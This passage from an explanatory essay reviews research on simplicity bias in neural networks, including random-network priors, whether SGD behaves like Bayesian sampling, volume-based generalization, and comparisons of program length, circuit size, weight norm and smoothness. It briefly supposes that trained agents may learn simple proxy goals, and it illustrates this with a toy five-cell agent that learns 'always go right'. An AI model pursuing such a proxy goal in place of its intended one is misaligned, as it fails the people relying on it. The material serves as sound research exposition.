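The two kinds of network also made different mistakes. With σ_w = 1, the most common learned function was typically simpler than the target, while with σ_w = 8 the learned functions were typically more complex. The bias that helped the σ_w = 1 networks on simple targets thus also led them to learn rules that were too simple. Some argue that agents will make the same kind of error by learning simple proxy goals, but this experiment tested only functions of seven bits.

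In another test, the researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it further made little difference to the networks with σ_w = 1, which rarely learned functions much more complex than the target, but it increased the errors of the networks with σ_w = 8. This supports the view that the weakly biased networks generalized badly because they kept finding complex functions that fit the data.

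Larger networks behaved similarly. Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. Larger weights and more layers made the networks worse at classifying new images. With random parameters, increasing σ_w from 1 to 2 also made complex labelings of the digits much more likely.

Changing σ_w affects the prior, where training starts, and how easily it proceeds. To test the starting point separately, Teney and colleagues took an architecture with a simplicity bias and initialized it with parameters that computed a complex function. Training still did not lead to complex solutions, so in that case, at least, the architecture mattered more than the initial function.

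### Untrained transformers

Transformers combine components that raise complexity with others that lower it. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022), Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues compared random transformers with random LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time. They measured sensitivity, the probability that flipping one random bit of a random input changes the output. Sensitivity is close to 1/2 for a typical function and exactly 1 for parity.

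For each configuration, the researchers sampled between 75 and 1,000 models, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had very low sensitivity. LSTMs were more sensitive, but less so than a typical function. Those weights are much larger than in practice, where the initial weights of a layer 256 neurons wide would have a standard deviation of 1/16. With realistic weights, both architectures had low sensitivity. Transformers were still less sensitive than LSTMs, but by a smaller margin.

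In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) generated sequences of ten binary tokens with untrained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using new random weights for each sequence. They measured a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0000000000 scores 1 and 0101010101 scores 2. The probability of a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. Trained versions of GPT-2 were even more strongly biased toward simple sequences. They also generated 100,000 sequences of 100 tokens from both the untrained and trained models, and these were simpler on average than uniformly random sequences.

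Teney and colleagues repeated the test with modified versions of GPT-2, generating 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from each. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler. Replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex, as did increasing the scale of the signals. So the bias in transformers seems to come from the same components as the bias in simpler networks.

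These experiments, however, measure the complexity of generated sequences, not of the function that assigns a next token to every possible context. A model whose output depended little on its context would keep producing the same token, which makes very simple text. The results therefore fit a preference for insensitive functions, but are weaker evidence for a general preference for short programs.

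### Limits of the measurements

Researchers have counted functions directly only in networks with a handful of binary inputs. With 30 binary inputs, there are so many possible functions that counting could measure only the likeliest ones, such as the constant functions. Studies of larger networks rely on approximations or on a single property such as sensitivity. They also restrict the inputs, for example to 1,000 photographs, so two networks count as computing the same function if they agree on those photographs, even if they differ everywhere else. None of the networks in these experiments were agents; they were classifiers, two-input functions or sequence generators.

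It is also uncertain how much the bias at initialization explains about large trained models. Weights and signals change size during training, and Teney and colleagues point out that large signals in a trained model can raise complexity just as large initial weights do. Mingard and colleagues tried to explain why networks generalize at all, not why some generalize better than others. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds.

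## Whether training preserves the bias

In practice, people train networks with SGD, which starts from a single random draw of the parameters and changes it step by step, rather than drawing new parameters until a draw fits the data. SGD could therefore favor quite different functions from the ones that random draws favor. Experiments comparing the two methods have given conflicting results.

### SGD compared with Bayesian updating

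If SGD preserved the prior's bias exactly, it would find each function f that fits the training data with probability P(f)/P(U), where P(U) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. This is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that Bayes' rule gives f once the training data have ruled out every function that gets a label wrong. Calling SGD a Bayesian sampler means claiming that it finds f with roughly this probability.

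For example, the ten-weight perceptron that can steer the agent in the five cells fits the training data if it moves the agent right from cells 1 to 4 when the square is in cell 5. It does this when the negative of the square's weight for cell 5 is lower than the agent's weights for cells 1 to 4. All five numbers come from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the lowest, and P(U) is 1/5. Updating on that data therefore multiplies the probability of every policy that fits by five. "Always go right" rises from 1 in 210 to 1 in 42, and "go toward the green square" from 1 in 22,400 to 1 in 4,480, so the odds between them stay at 107 to 1.

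Suppose instead that gradient descent trains the same perceptron to choose "right" in the four training states. Each example raises the agent's weight for its own cell and the square's weight for cell 5. The other five weights keep their starting values, because no training example involves them. After long training the raised weights are much larger than the rest, so the agent goes right from cells 1 to 4 wherever the square is. In cell 5 its action still depends on the starting weights, and with probability 1/5 it chooses "right" there for all four positions of the square. Gradient descent thus produces "always go right" far more often than Bayesian updating does, and it never produces "go toward the green square". In this toy case, training strengthens the preference for the simpler policy.

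Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two probabilities in much larger networks. In their main test, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each to tell odd from even handwritten digits, using 10,000 images. They identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 other images, so 2^100, or about 10^30, functions fit the training data.

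To estimate how often SGD finds each function, the researchers trained the network a million times from new random parameters, stopped each run once it made no training errors, and counted the labelings. They estimated the Bayesian posterior with a Gaussian process, a mathematical description of how the outputs of an infinitely wide random network vary together. Drawing parameters at random would not have worked, since practically no draw would fit 10,000 images. With the Gaussian process, they could condition on the training labels by calculation and then directly sample a million labelings of the other images.

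The two methods produced largely the same functions. The 913 labelings that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the Gaussian process samples. A few tens of labelings made up 90 percent of the probability under either method, and their probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average error on the 100 images was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues also found strong correlations for convolutional networks that classified clothing, for an LSTM that classified film reviews, and for several variants of SGD. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images made the match closer.

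Their explanation is that some functions occupy vastly larger regions of parameter space than others. SGD starts at a random point, so it is much more likely to reach a huge region than a tiny one, even though it doesn't sample regions exactly by size. This argument holds only if the differences in size are large enough to outweigh everything else that affects where SGD ends up.

An experiment with corrupted labels supports that condition. When the researchers randomized 20 percent of the training labels, the posterior became less concentrated and the match between SGD and the Gaussian process became much worse. SGD's average error was 13.4 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the Gaussian process. Labelings that both methods found still accounted for 99.3 percent of the Gaussian process's probability, but only 24.3 percent of SGD's. With noisy data, SGD mostly found functions that random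 sampling rarely or never produced.

Training settings also mattered. With Adam (a common variant of SGD) and a loss often used for classification, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 images increased the average error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. Quadrupling the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, then lowered the error to 2.14 percent. With a different loss, larger batches reduced the error.

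Mingard and colleagues treat such differences as second-order effects. That seems fair for explaining why networks generalize at all, since a factor of ten is small on a scale of 30 orders of magnitude. But it can make a large difference when comparing two particular functions. If each probability could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, prior odds of 107 to 1 could become anything from about even to more than 10,000 to 1.

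### The volume hypothesis

The volume hypothesis is the related claim that, among all parameter settings with zero training error, those that generalize well fill a much larger volume than those that generalize badly. If so, a typical network that fits the data will also do well on new inputs, whatever method found it.

Chiang and colleagues (2022) proposed the hypothesis in *Loss landscapes are all you need* and tested it by "guess and check". They drew every weight at random from between −1 and 1 and kept the network if it fit the training data. Among networks with similar training loss, adjusted for the size of the weights, the random ones did about as well on new images as those trained with SGD. They concluded that the architecture explains most of generalization and that SGD's own bias is secondary.

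Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to a poor starting point for SGD. They repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method, all of which fit the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With initial weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6 percent accuracy on new images and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. With the smaller initial weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3 percent, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

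The large initial weights hurt SGD because they make the network's outputs large. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, its loss and gradients are already close to zero, so SGD practically stops while the boundary between the two classes is still close to some training images. Guess and check doesn't have this problem, because rescaling a layer of the ReLU networks leaves the classification unchanged.

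Peleg and Hein then ran SGD starting from networks already found by guess and check. These networks made no training errors, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. So the networks that generalized best took up only a small part of the volume of networks that fit the data, contrary to the volume hypothesis.

They also made the networks wider, which improved SGD but left guess and check about the same. This suggests that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Making the networks deeper worsened guess and check, and SGD either got worse or stayed the same, which suggests that the harm comes from the architecture. They don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

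Peleg and Hein used at most 32 training images in these experiments because random networks would take too many tries to fit a larger set. Coin flips would match 16 two-class labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels once in about four billion. Random networks can fit the labels more or less often than coin flips, but the number of tries needed still grows exponentially with the number of images.

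*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) avoids the waiting by using methods from statistical physics to estimate how much of parameter space corresponds to each level of training and test error. It studied a small network that learned to separate points on spirals. Among the parameter settings that fit the training data, those filling the most volume had very high test accuracy, which rose with the network's depth.

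In *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability*, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a technique from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms, to larger training sets. "Entropy" here means the logarithm of a volume in parameter space. According to Pakman and colleagues, in many of the models the volume at low training loss was largest at a test performance similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

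A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), reports that networks sampled by volume were also more robust than networks trained with AdamW, another variant of SGD. After memorizing new, noisy data, the sampled networks still scored about 95 percent on their original arithmetic task, while the AdamW networks fell to about 75 percent.

### Counting networks with the Wang–Landau method

Pakman and colleagues noticed that the experiments against the volume hypothesis used very small training sets and those in its favor used large ones. They therefore studied intermediate sizes of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. They restricted every weight to +1 or −1 to make counting possible.

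Their smallest network has 75,958 weights, each with two possible values, which gives 2^75,958 settings. An ordinary random walk through these settings would spend nearly all its time among networks that fit the data badly, because there are so many more of them. Let A be the number of training images a network classifies correctly, Q its test accuracy, and g(A, Q) the number of settings that give both. The Wang–Landau method steers the walk away from combinations of A and Q for which g is large, and estimates g as the walk proceeds.

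1. Set the estimate of g to 1 for every combination. Choose a factor c greater than 1, usually e ≈ 2.718.

2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and calculate the new accuracies, A′ and Q′.

3. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)). The walk always accepts a move to a combination it believes to be rarer. It accepts a move to one it believes to be a thousand times more common only once in a thousand tries.

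4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by c and record a visit there.

5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, clear the record of visits, replace c with its square root, and go on. Stop when c is almost exactly 1.

When the visits are equal, dividing by the estimated g has canceled the differences between the true counts, so the estimates must be proportional to those counts. Pakman and colleagues ran four or six such walks at once over overlapping ranges of accuracy and let them exchange networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

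The counts of networks that fit all the training images peaked sharply at one test accuracy, so a network sampled at random from them would almost always have an accuracy close to that value. The table compares this peak accuracy with the average test accuracies for gradient descent (GD), which uses all the training images at every step, and SGD, which uses small batches. Each cell lists the percentages for random sampling, GD and SGD, in that order.

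| Data and network | 30 images | 300 images | 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| Digits, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| Digits, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Clothing, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
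| Clothing, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Clothing, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient training beat random sampling in every comparison, but by less as the data grew. Its lead was 17 to 30 percentage points with 30 images and 5 to 14 with 600. All twelve gaps shrank between 30 and 300 images, and four widened again between 300 and 600, though by less than the typical variation between training runs. GD also did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 cases, so the lead over random sampling doesn't seem to come from the randomness of small batches.

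Pakman and colleagues conclude that SGD's own bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This result fits both sets of earlier experiments. But an accuracy gap in percentage points tends to narrow as all the methods approach 100 percent. With the base network on digits, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as GD at 30 images and 2.2 times as many at 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Six hundred images is also a very small training set, and networks in practice have continuous weights.

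### How data change the best trade

More data should help random sampling, because inaccurate functions become less likely to fit the training data by chance. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. If ε is 10 percent, this probability is about 35 percent for ten examples and about 0.1 percent for 64.

In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of the study that varied the bias of tanh networks, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used this probability to predict the complexity of the functions that training finds. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the prior probability of that level by the chance that its most accurate functions fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends in networks trained with a variant of SGD, whether the networks' simplicity bias was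 strong or weak. As the training set grew, the predictions concentrated around the complexity of the true function.

So a simplicity bias does not mean that training finds the simplest function of all. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this into a theory of which features a network uses. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed wherever its predictions are off. If the rule p takes L(p) bits and its predictions cost D(p) more bits per example than the best possible ones, a learner with N examples should minimize

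L(p) + N · D(p)

With little data the length of the rule matters most, so a crude shortcut wins. Each further example adds to the cost of the shortcut's mistakes. A longer, more accurate rule takes over when

N > (L_long − L_short) / (D_short − D_long)

For example, if a shortcut is wrong for one example in a hundred, encoding its mistakes takes about 0.08 bits per example. A perfect rule whose description is 100 bits longer becomes the better choice after about 1,240 examples.

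Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, each labeled as below or above 5. The label was based on the digit's shape, and its color was an easy but less reliable clue. In other versions, a pattern in the last column of pixels was highly informative, but a network had to memorize many arbitrary patterns to use it.

As the training set grew, networks went from relying on color to relying on shape, and then, where the patterns were available, to relying on the patterns. Making color less reliable made networks switch to shape earlier, and adding more patterns delayed the switch from shape to the patterns. Across all versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden jump.

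The same theory implies that more data can do harm. Shape is the clue that would still work if the colors and patterns changed, and the networks relied on it most when they had an intermediate amount of data. With more examples than that, learning the patterns became worthwhile.

The test depends on a particular measure of description length. Marty and colleagues trained networks on one clue at a time and added up the extra prediction error before the network learned it. A "simple" clue is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The theory correctly predicts what happens when several clues compete, but it doesn't show that networks tend to learn rules that are short in some independent language.

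In the five-cell example, "always go right" and "go toward the green square" both make no mistakes in training, so D is zero for both. Under the formula, more episodes of the same kind would therefore never offset the extra length of a longer rule, but occasional episodes with the square somewhere else would. Marty and colleagues likewise expect more varied training environments to make the switch happen earlier.

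Networks also move from simple to complex patterns within a single training run. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on ordinary photographs and tested them during training on altered ones. In one test, they edited photographs of one class, such as airplanes, until their average pixel values and the correlations between pairs of pixels matched those of a second class, such as birds. After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned more than 40 percent of the edited images to the second class, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing among the ten classes.

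The researchers also generated images that had the right low-order statistics but were otherwise as random as possible. Accuracy peaked first on images with only the right pixel values and later on images with the right correlations. By the end of training, the networks often did worse than chance on both.

Language models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters learned in a similar order, first how often each token occurs and then how often one token follows another. Their predictions on text generated from these frequencies alone then got worse, before improving again in the larger models. Belrose and colleagues attribute the recovery to the models' growing ability to pick up patterns from the text in their input. A preference for simple patterns early in training therefore does not guarantee that the finished network will rely on them.

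### The missing link between simplicity and generalization

Even if training does preserve a bias toward simple functions, that would explain generalization only if simple functions tend to be right. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* examines this assumption. The classical theorem offered in its support is about the set of functions a method can choose from. If that set is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, good performance on enough training data probably carries over to new data, however complicated the individual functions are. Neural networks can fit even random labels, so the theorem does not apply to them. The paper's authors know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of a single function, though they do not claim to have checked every result.

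Some bounds come close. Mingard and colleagues use one that applies to Bayesian sampling and, leaving out smaller terms, limits the error ε after m examples to

ε ≲ ln(1/P(U)) / m

If the true function has a prior probability of 2^(−20), then P(U) is at least that large, and the error after 1,000 examples is at most about 1.4 percent. But if the true function has a prior probability of 2^(−1,000,000), the bound may guarantee nothing. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* makes this objection to all such bounds. They are tight only when the functions that fit the data are probable under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the task.

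The paper considers several ways to defend the assumption. One is that the world is simple, which the authors find too sweeping to explain much. Another is that the simplicity might come partly from people, who decide what to measure, how to classify it and what to put in a dataset. A more modest option is to justify the assumption separately for each kind of task.

The classical theorem also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the training data. In the five-cell example, the green square would then always be at the right-hand end, so "always go right" and "go toward the green square" would both make no errors. A proof that simple functions generalize in this sense would therefore apply equally to both rules, even though one ignores the square.

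## Program length, circuit size, parameter count and smoothness compared

The experiments described so far measured simplicity in several ways, including Lempel–Ziv complexity, entropy, sensitivity and the number of examples a network needs to learn a rule. A result about one measure carries over to another only if both put functions in roughly the same order. Carlsmith declines to assume "simplicity realism", his term for the view that simplicity is something objective that all the usual measures track imperfectly. The measures agree about many functions, but the cases where they disagree help to show which kind of simplicity networks favor.

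### Four families of measure

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Arguments about AI goals often use a variant, in which Hubinger imagines rewriting the algorithm inside a trained network in a language such as Python and asks how long the code would be. Carlsmith calls this "re-writing simplicity". It applies to the algorithm rather than the function, so a network that computes a simple function in a roundabout way is simple by K(f) but complex by re-writing simplicity. Both measures depend on the choice of programming language.

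The size of a Boolean circuit is the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in it, each of which performs one operation. A program can run the same line a million times, but a circuit needs separate gates for every repetition. A formula is a circuit that cannot reuse an intermediate result, so it is often larger than one that can.

Carlsmith's "parameter simplicity" is roughly the number of parameters a network uses to encode an algorithm. Carlsmith prefers it to re-writing simplicity because it doesn't require translating the algorithm into an arbitrary language and it concerns a resource that SGD has to work with. An algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more for other things that increase reward. This reasoning is weaker for a network with parameters to spare. But many networks train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so discourages the use of extra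 weights even when there are plenty. Researchers therefore also study weight norms, which measure the total size of the weights, for example by adding up their squares.

Smoothness can mean low sensitivity to input changes or low frequency in the Fourier sense. Mingard and colleagues noted in 2019 that theorists use smoothness as a tractable proxy for complexity, but that it measures Kolmogorov complexity only very roughly.

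The two named policies for the five cells rank in the same order under all four measures. "Always go right" is a constant function, so it needs almost no code, no gates and no nonzero weights apart from a bias, and its output never changes. "Go toward the green square" is slightly more complex by every measure. Under the second policy, the agent goes right if it is in cell 1, if the square is in cell 5, if the agent is in cell 2 and the square is not in cell 1, or if the agent is in cell 3 and the square is in cell 4. A circuit for this rule needs only six gates.

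### Parity

A program for the parity of seven bits only has to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. A circuit can combine the bits two at a time. To test whether exactly one of two bits is 1, it computes "a or b, and not both", which takes four gates. Seven bits take six such tests, or 24 gates.

By other measures parity is extremely complex. Its sensitivity is 1, the highest possible value. Its shortest formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is also very long. A DNF formula consists of clauses joined by OR, and each clause consists of literals joined by AND. A literal is an input or its negation, and the formula's length is its number of literals. For parity, each clause has to include all seven inputs, because a clause that left one out would cover both an odd and an even case. There are 64 odd cases, so the formula has 64 × 7 = 448 literals. Parity needs this many even though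 the definition also allows a single NOT in front of the whole formula, and no function of seven bits needs more.

The table compares parity with two simpler functions and a typical function with no pattern. The formula lengths follow the definition in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), which also gives the rough Lempel–Ziv and formula values for the patternless function.

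| Function of seven bits | Lempel–Ziv complexity | Literals in shortest DNF formula | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only if all seven bits are 1 | 17.5 | 7 | 0.016 |
| Copy the first bit | 21 | 1 | 0.14 |
| Parity | 91 | 448 | 1 |
| Typical patternless function | roughly 128 | roughly 128 | about 0.5 |

Parity is simpler than a typical function by Lempel–Ziv complexity and far simpler by program length, but more complex by formula length and sensitivity. The functions in the top two rows also rank in opposite orders by Lempel–Ziv complexity and formula length.

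Parity is complex for neural networks. The evidence includes De Palma and colleagues' result on random networks and findings from training that Mingard reviews. Transformers readily learn functions that depend on a few of their input bits, but have great difficulty learning the parity of all of them unless researchers take special measures. Parity has a short program and a small circuit, so neither is enough to make a function likely. Researchers still use parity to probe networks. For example, *Sometimes less is more* (2026) builds its training data from noisy parities to control how predictive each feature is and how easily a network can learn it.

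Program length and formula length also differ on repeating patterns. If a function's list of outputs repeats 0100, the function is 1 exactly when its last two input bits are 01, so its formula needs only two literals however many inputs there are. If the list repeats 01001 instead, the program is hardly any longer, and Mingard finds that Lempel–Ziv complexity grows at a similar rate for both patterns. But the formula for the five-digit pattern keeps growing as inputs are added, because no fixed set of input bits determines the position in a cycle of five.

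The preference for smoothness depends partly on the activation function, as the random networks showed. Teney (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias*, made the activation function learnable. On image tasks, the best learned functions were nearly identical to ReLU and a close relative of it. On tabular data, regression and some algorithmic tasks, activation functions that favor more complex outputs worked better.

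### Long computations and memorized tables

Some functions have a short program but no small circuit. Suppose we write every function of 30 bits as its list of outputs, sort the lists alphabetically, and pick the first function that no circuit with a million gates or fewer can compute. A short program can find this function by trying all circuits up to that size, although the search would take an absurdly long time. Such a function must exist because there are fewer circuits of that size than functions of 30 bits. *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) gives an upper bound of (3T²)^T on the number of circuits with T gates. For a million gates that is less than 2^42,000,000, while there are 2^1,073,741,824 functions of 30 bits.

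An ordinary network passes its input through a fixed number of layers, so it cannot run the search either. If it stores each number in a fixed number of bits, a circuit of roughly proportional size can compute anything it can, so it would need a very large number of weights to compute this function. Jacot therefore expects a preference for small circuits to do worse than a preference for short programs when a task's running time is much larger than the length of its description. The restriction does not apply to networks that run in a loop, or to transformers that write out intermediate steps before answering, as reasoning models do, provided they can write as many as they need.

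A memorized table with no pattern is complex by nearly every measure. For 20 input bits, it takes about a million bits to write down, almost always needs more than 30,000 gates, and has a sensitivity of about 1/2. Networks can memorize such tables, but some training methods push them away from it. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) followed networks learning multiplication with remainders, a task on which networks can memorize the training examples long before they generalize. Complexity, measured by how far the networks could be compressed, rose during memorization and fell as they generalized. Networks that were trained without regularization (a penalty such as weight decay) and failed to generalize stayed at high complexity.

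A few rare exceptions to a rule add to program length and formula size but barely affect smoothness, which is averaged over all inputs. Take a function of 20 bits that outputs 1 for ten scattered inputs and 0 for the other million or so. A program has to list the exceptions at about 20 bits each, or 200 bits in all, and a DNF formula needs up to 200 literals. But the sensitivity is only about 0.00002, because a random flip almost never reaches an exception.

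### Weight norm and formula length

Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, studied small networks that match DNF formulas exactly. Mingard's thesis gives the construction. Each hidden neuron represents one clause, and its first-layer weights are +1 for inputs that must be 1, −1 for inputs that must be 0, and 0 for inputs that do not matter. Its bias is one minus its number of +1 weights. For the clause "x₁ and not x₂", the weights are +1 and −1 and the bias is 0, so the neuron outputs 1 for the input 10 and 0 for the other three inputs. The second layer acts as OR, and a global sign can reverse the answer.

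The first-layer norm (the sum of the squared weights) then equals the number of literals. So the smallest first-layer norm with which the network can compute f equals the length of f's shortest DNF formula. The theorem depends on the special construction. In an ordinary network, the weights vary continuously and the biases are not tied to them.

This model shows how weight decay affects which functions a learner tends to learn. Mingard trained networks with seven inputs by a random walk through the weight settings, which tended to reject changes that increased the error or the norm. An approximate calculation shows that a weight-decay penalty of strength λ multiplies the probability of a function f by e^(−λK), where K is the length of the shortest formula for f. The calculation assumes that most of each function's probability comes from its smallest-norm weight settings.

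Without the penalty, the networks eventually learned the parity of up to four of the seven bits, but never did better than guessing on the parity of six or seven. Adding the penalty let them learn the simpler parities from less data. On four-bit parity, the first layer came to contain exactly the eight clauses of the shortest formula. For parities of more than four bits, the penalty could not compensate for the functions' initial rarity.

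On seven-bit parity, more training data made the networks perform worse. Mingard explains this with a four-bit example in which a preference for simple rules leads a learner to a false one. The outputs of four-bit parity, in order, are 0110100110010110. If the learner sees the first four and chooses the shortest formula that fits, it learns the parity of the last two bits, predicts 0110 repeatedly, and gets 4 of the remaining 12 outputs right. If it sees the first eight, it learns the parity of the last three bits and gets all eight remaining outputs wrong.

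In these networks, formula length also predicted a function's probability under random weights better than Lempel–Ziv complexity did, at least for three and four inputs, where there are few enough functions to sample properly. This is to be expected because the architecture is built out of clauses. Mingard concludes that no single ranking by complexity holds for all learning systems, since different architectures rank functions differently even when all of them are strongly biased.

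### Weight norm and circuit size

Jacot connects circuit size to a weight norm in deep networks with residual connections (ResNets). These networks output real numbers, which a circuit can only approximate. Let C(f, ε) be the size of the smallest circuit that computes f with an error of at most ε. For many functions, C(f, ε) grows like ε^(−γ) as ε shrinks, so halving the allowed error multiplies the number of gates by 2^γ. Jacot studies functions with γ above 2, which appear to include language modeling, and infers that its γ is about 18 from published results on how language models' error falls with more data.

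The norm gives more weight to parameters that have more influence on the output. In its simplest form it is

R(θ) = Σ |θ_i| · ‖∂f/∂θ_i‖

where the second factor measures how strongly the output responds to a change in parameter i. The proof uses a more complicated version, but the idea is the same. If R is small, most of the network's connections are dispensable. Deleting connections at random and strengthening the survivors leaves about R²/ε² of them while changing the output by only about ε. The remaining network is small enough to convert into a small circuit. For the opposite direction, Jacot takes a series of circuits that approximate f more and more closely and builds them into a single ResNet with a bounded norm.

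Converting a circuit into a ResNet and back can square the number of gates. If the smallest circuit that fits the data has 1,000 gates, minimizing the norm guarantees only a circuit with no more than about a million gates. Jacot suspects that the increase is this large only for circuits with very irregular intermediate steps. Even so, we cannot use the theorem to predict which of two circuits of similar size a network would learn.

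A small norm reflects both a small circuit and a smooth function, and these properties can vary independently. Both sides of Jacot's result include a term for how abruptly the function changes. A very simple circuit can compute a step from 0 to 1 at a threshold, but the step violates the continuity condition.

The result assumes that the network can be as deep and wide as necessary. It uses a different norm from the sum of squares that ordinary weight decay penalizes. Jacot does not prove that gradient descent would find a near-minimal network and leaves that to future work.

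### Weight norm and program length

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a link to program length itself. The theorem is about looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers again and again and add a position to their working memory at each step. Because they can run for any number of steps, they can carry out any computation. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step size δ, up to a fixed maximum. As K(f) grows,

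min ‖θ‖_p^p / δ^p ~ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The left side is the smallest sum of the p-th powers of the weights, measured in steps of δ, among all networks that compute f. If every nonzero weight is δ or −δ, the sum is the number of nonzero weights, N. The symbol ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program:

1. Write a fixed program that can simulate any looped transformer from a list of its weights.

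2. Remove every neuron that has no nonzero incoming weights. At most about N neurons remain.

3. List the nonzero weights. Giving the position of each one within its row takes about log₂ N bits, and the values and row counts add only a constant number of bits per weight.

4. The whole program has about N log₂ N bits, so K(f) cannot be much larger than that. Rearranging gives an N of at least about K/log₂ K.

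The other half turns a program into a network. It stores the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero weights:

1. Take a square table of weights with b rows and b columns, and make k of its entries nonzero. There are at least (b²/k)^k ways to choose them, so the pattern can store k log₂(b²/k) bits.

2. Choose b so that the table is mostly zeros. For a long program, each nonzero weight then stores nearly log₂ K bits, and about K/log₂ K of them are enough.

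3. Add a small circuit with one pointer for the row and one for the column. At each pass through the loop, it reads one entry of the table and writes it into the working memory.

4. Add a fixed interpreter that runs the program it finds there. The interpreter is the same size for every program, and the reading circuit needs only about b weights, so for long programs neither affects the total much.

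The logarithm appears in both halves because a nonzero weight carries most of its information in its position.

Musat also shows that if training with a suitable penalty on the weights found the best possible solution, that solution would compress the data almost as well as the best combination of a program and a list of corrections. The size of the penalty has to match the complexity of the task.

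### Why the smallest norm does not determine volume

These guarantees apply to the global optimum, the best network across all sizes and weight settings. Musat's proof does not address how SGD would find it. The network in the second half of the proof stores code as a pattern of zeros and interprets it. Many small error-reducing steps seem unlikely to assemble such a structure.

The theorem also cannot rank two functions whose shortest programs are close in length, such as 1,000,000 and 1,000,050 bits, because a ratio can approach 1 while the absolute difference stays large. The ratio approaches 1 slowly. For a program of 2^20 bits, K/log₂ K is about 52,000, but the table size that Musat chooses for the proof would require nearly 390,000 nonzero weights. Other table sizes would require fewer at that length.

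A more serious problem is that the evidence in the earlier sections concerned P(f), the share of parameter space that computes f, while the smallest norm describes only one point in that space. If one network with a very small norm computes f but few others do, f has a small norm even though P(f) is tiny.

Musat tested whether random weights would favor short programs as Solomonoff's distribution does, where a program's probability halves with every extra bit. Musat drew all weights independently from the same distribution and let the network grow without limit. If the expected number of nonzero weights also grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If it stays finite, almost every network produces no output, because output requires a neuron with both a nonzero incoming weight and a nonzero connection to the output. A few nonzero weights scattered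 over an enormous network almost never meet this condition.

These negative results are partial, because a network with a large norm can still compute a simple function. The case with ever more nonzero weights might therefore still favor short programs, a question Musat leaves open. Making probability fall exponentially with the smallest norm does not work either. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, and a probability that falls exponentially in K/log₂ K shrinks too slowly to offset their number, so the probabilities would add up to infinity.

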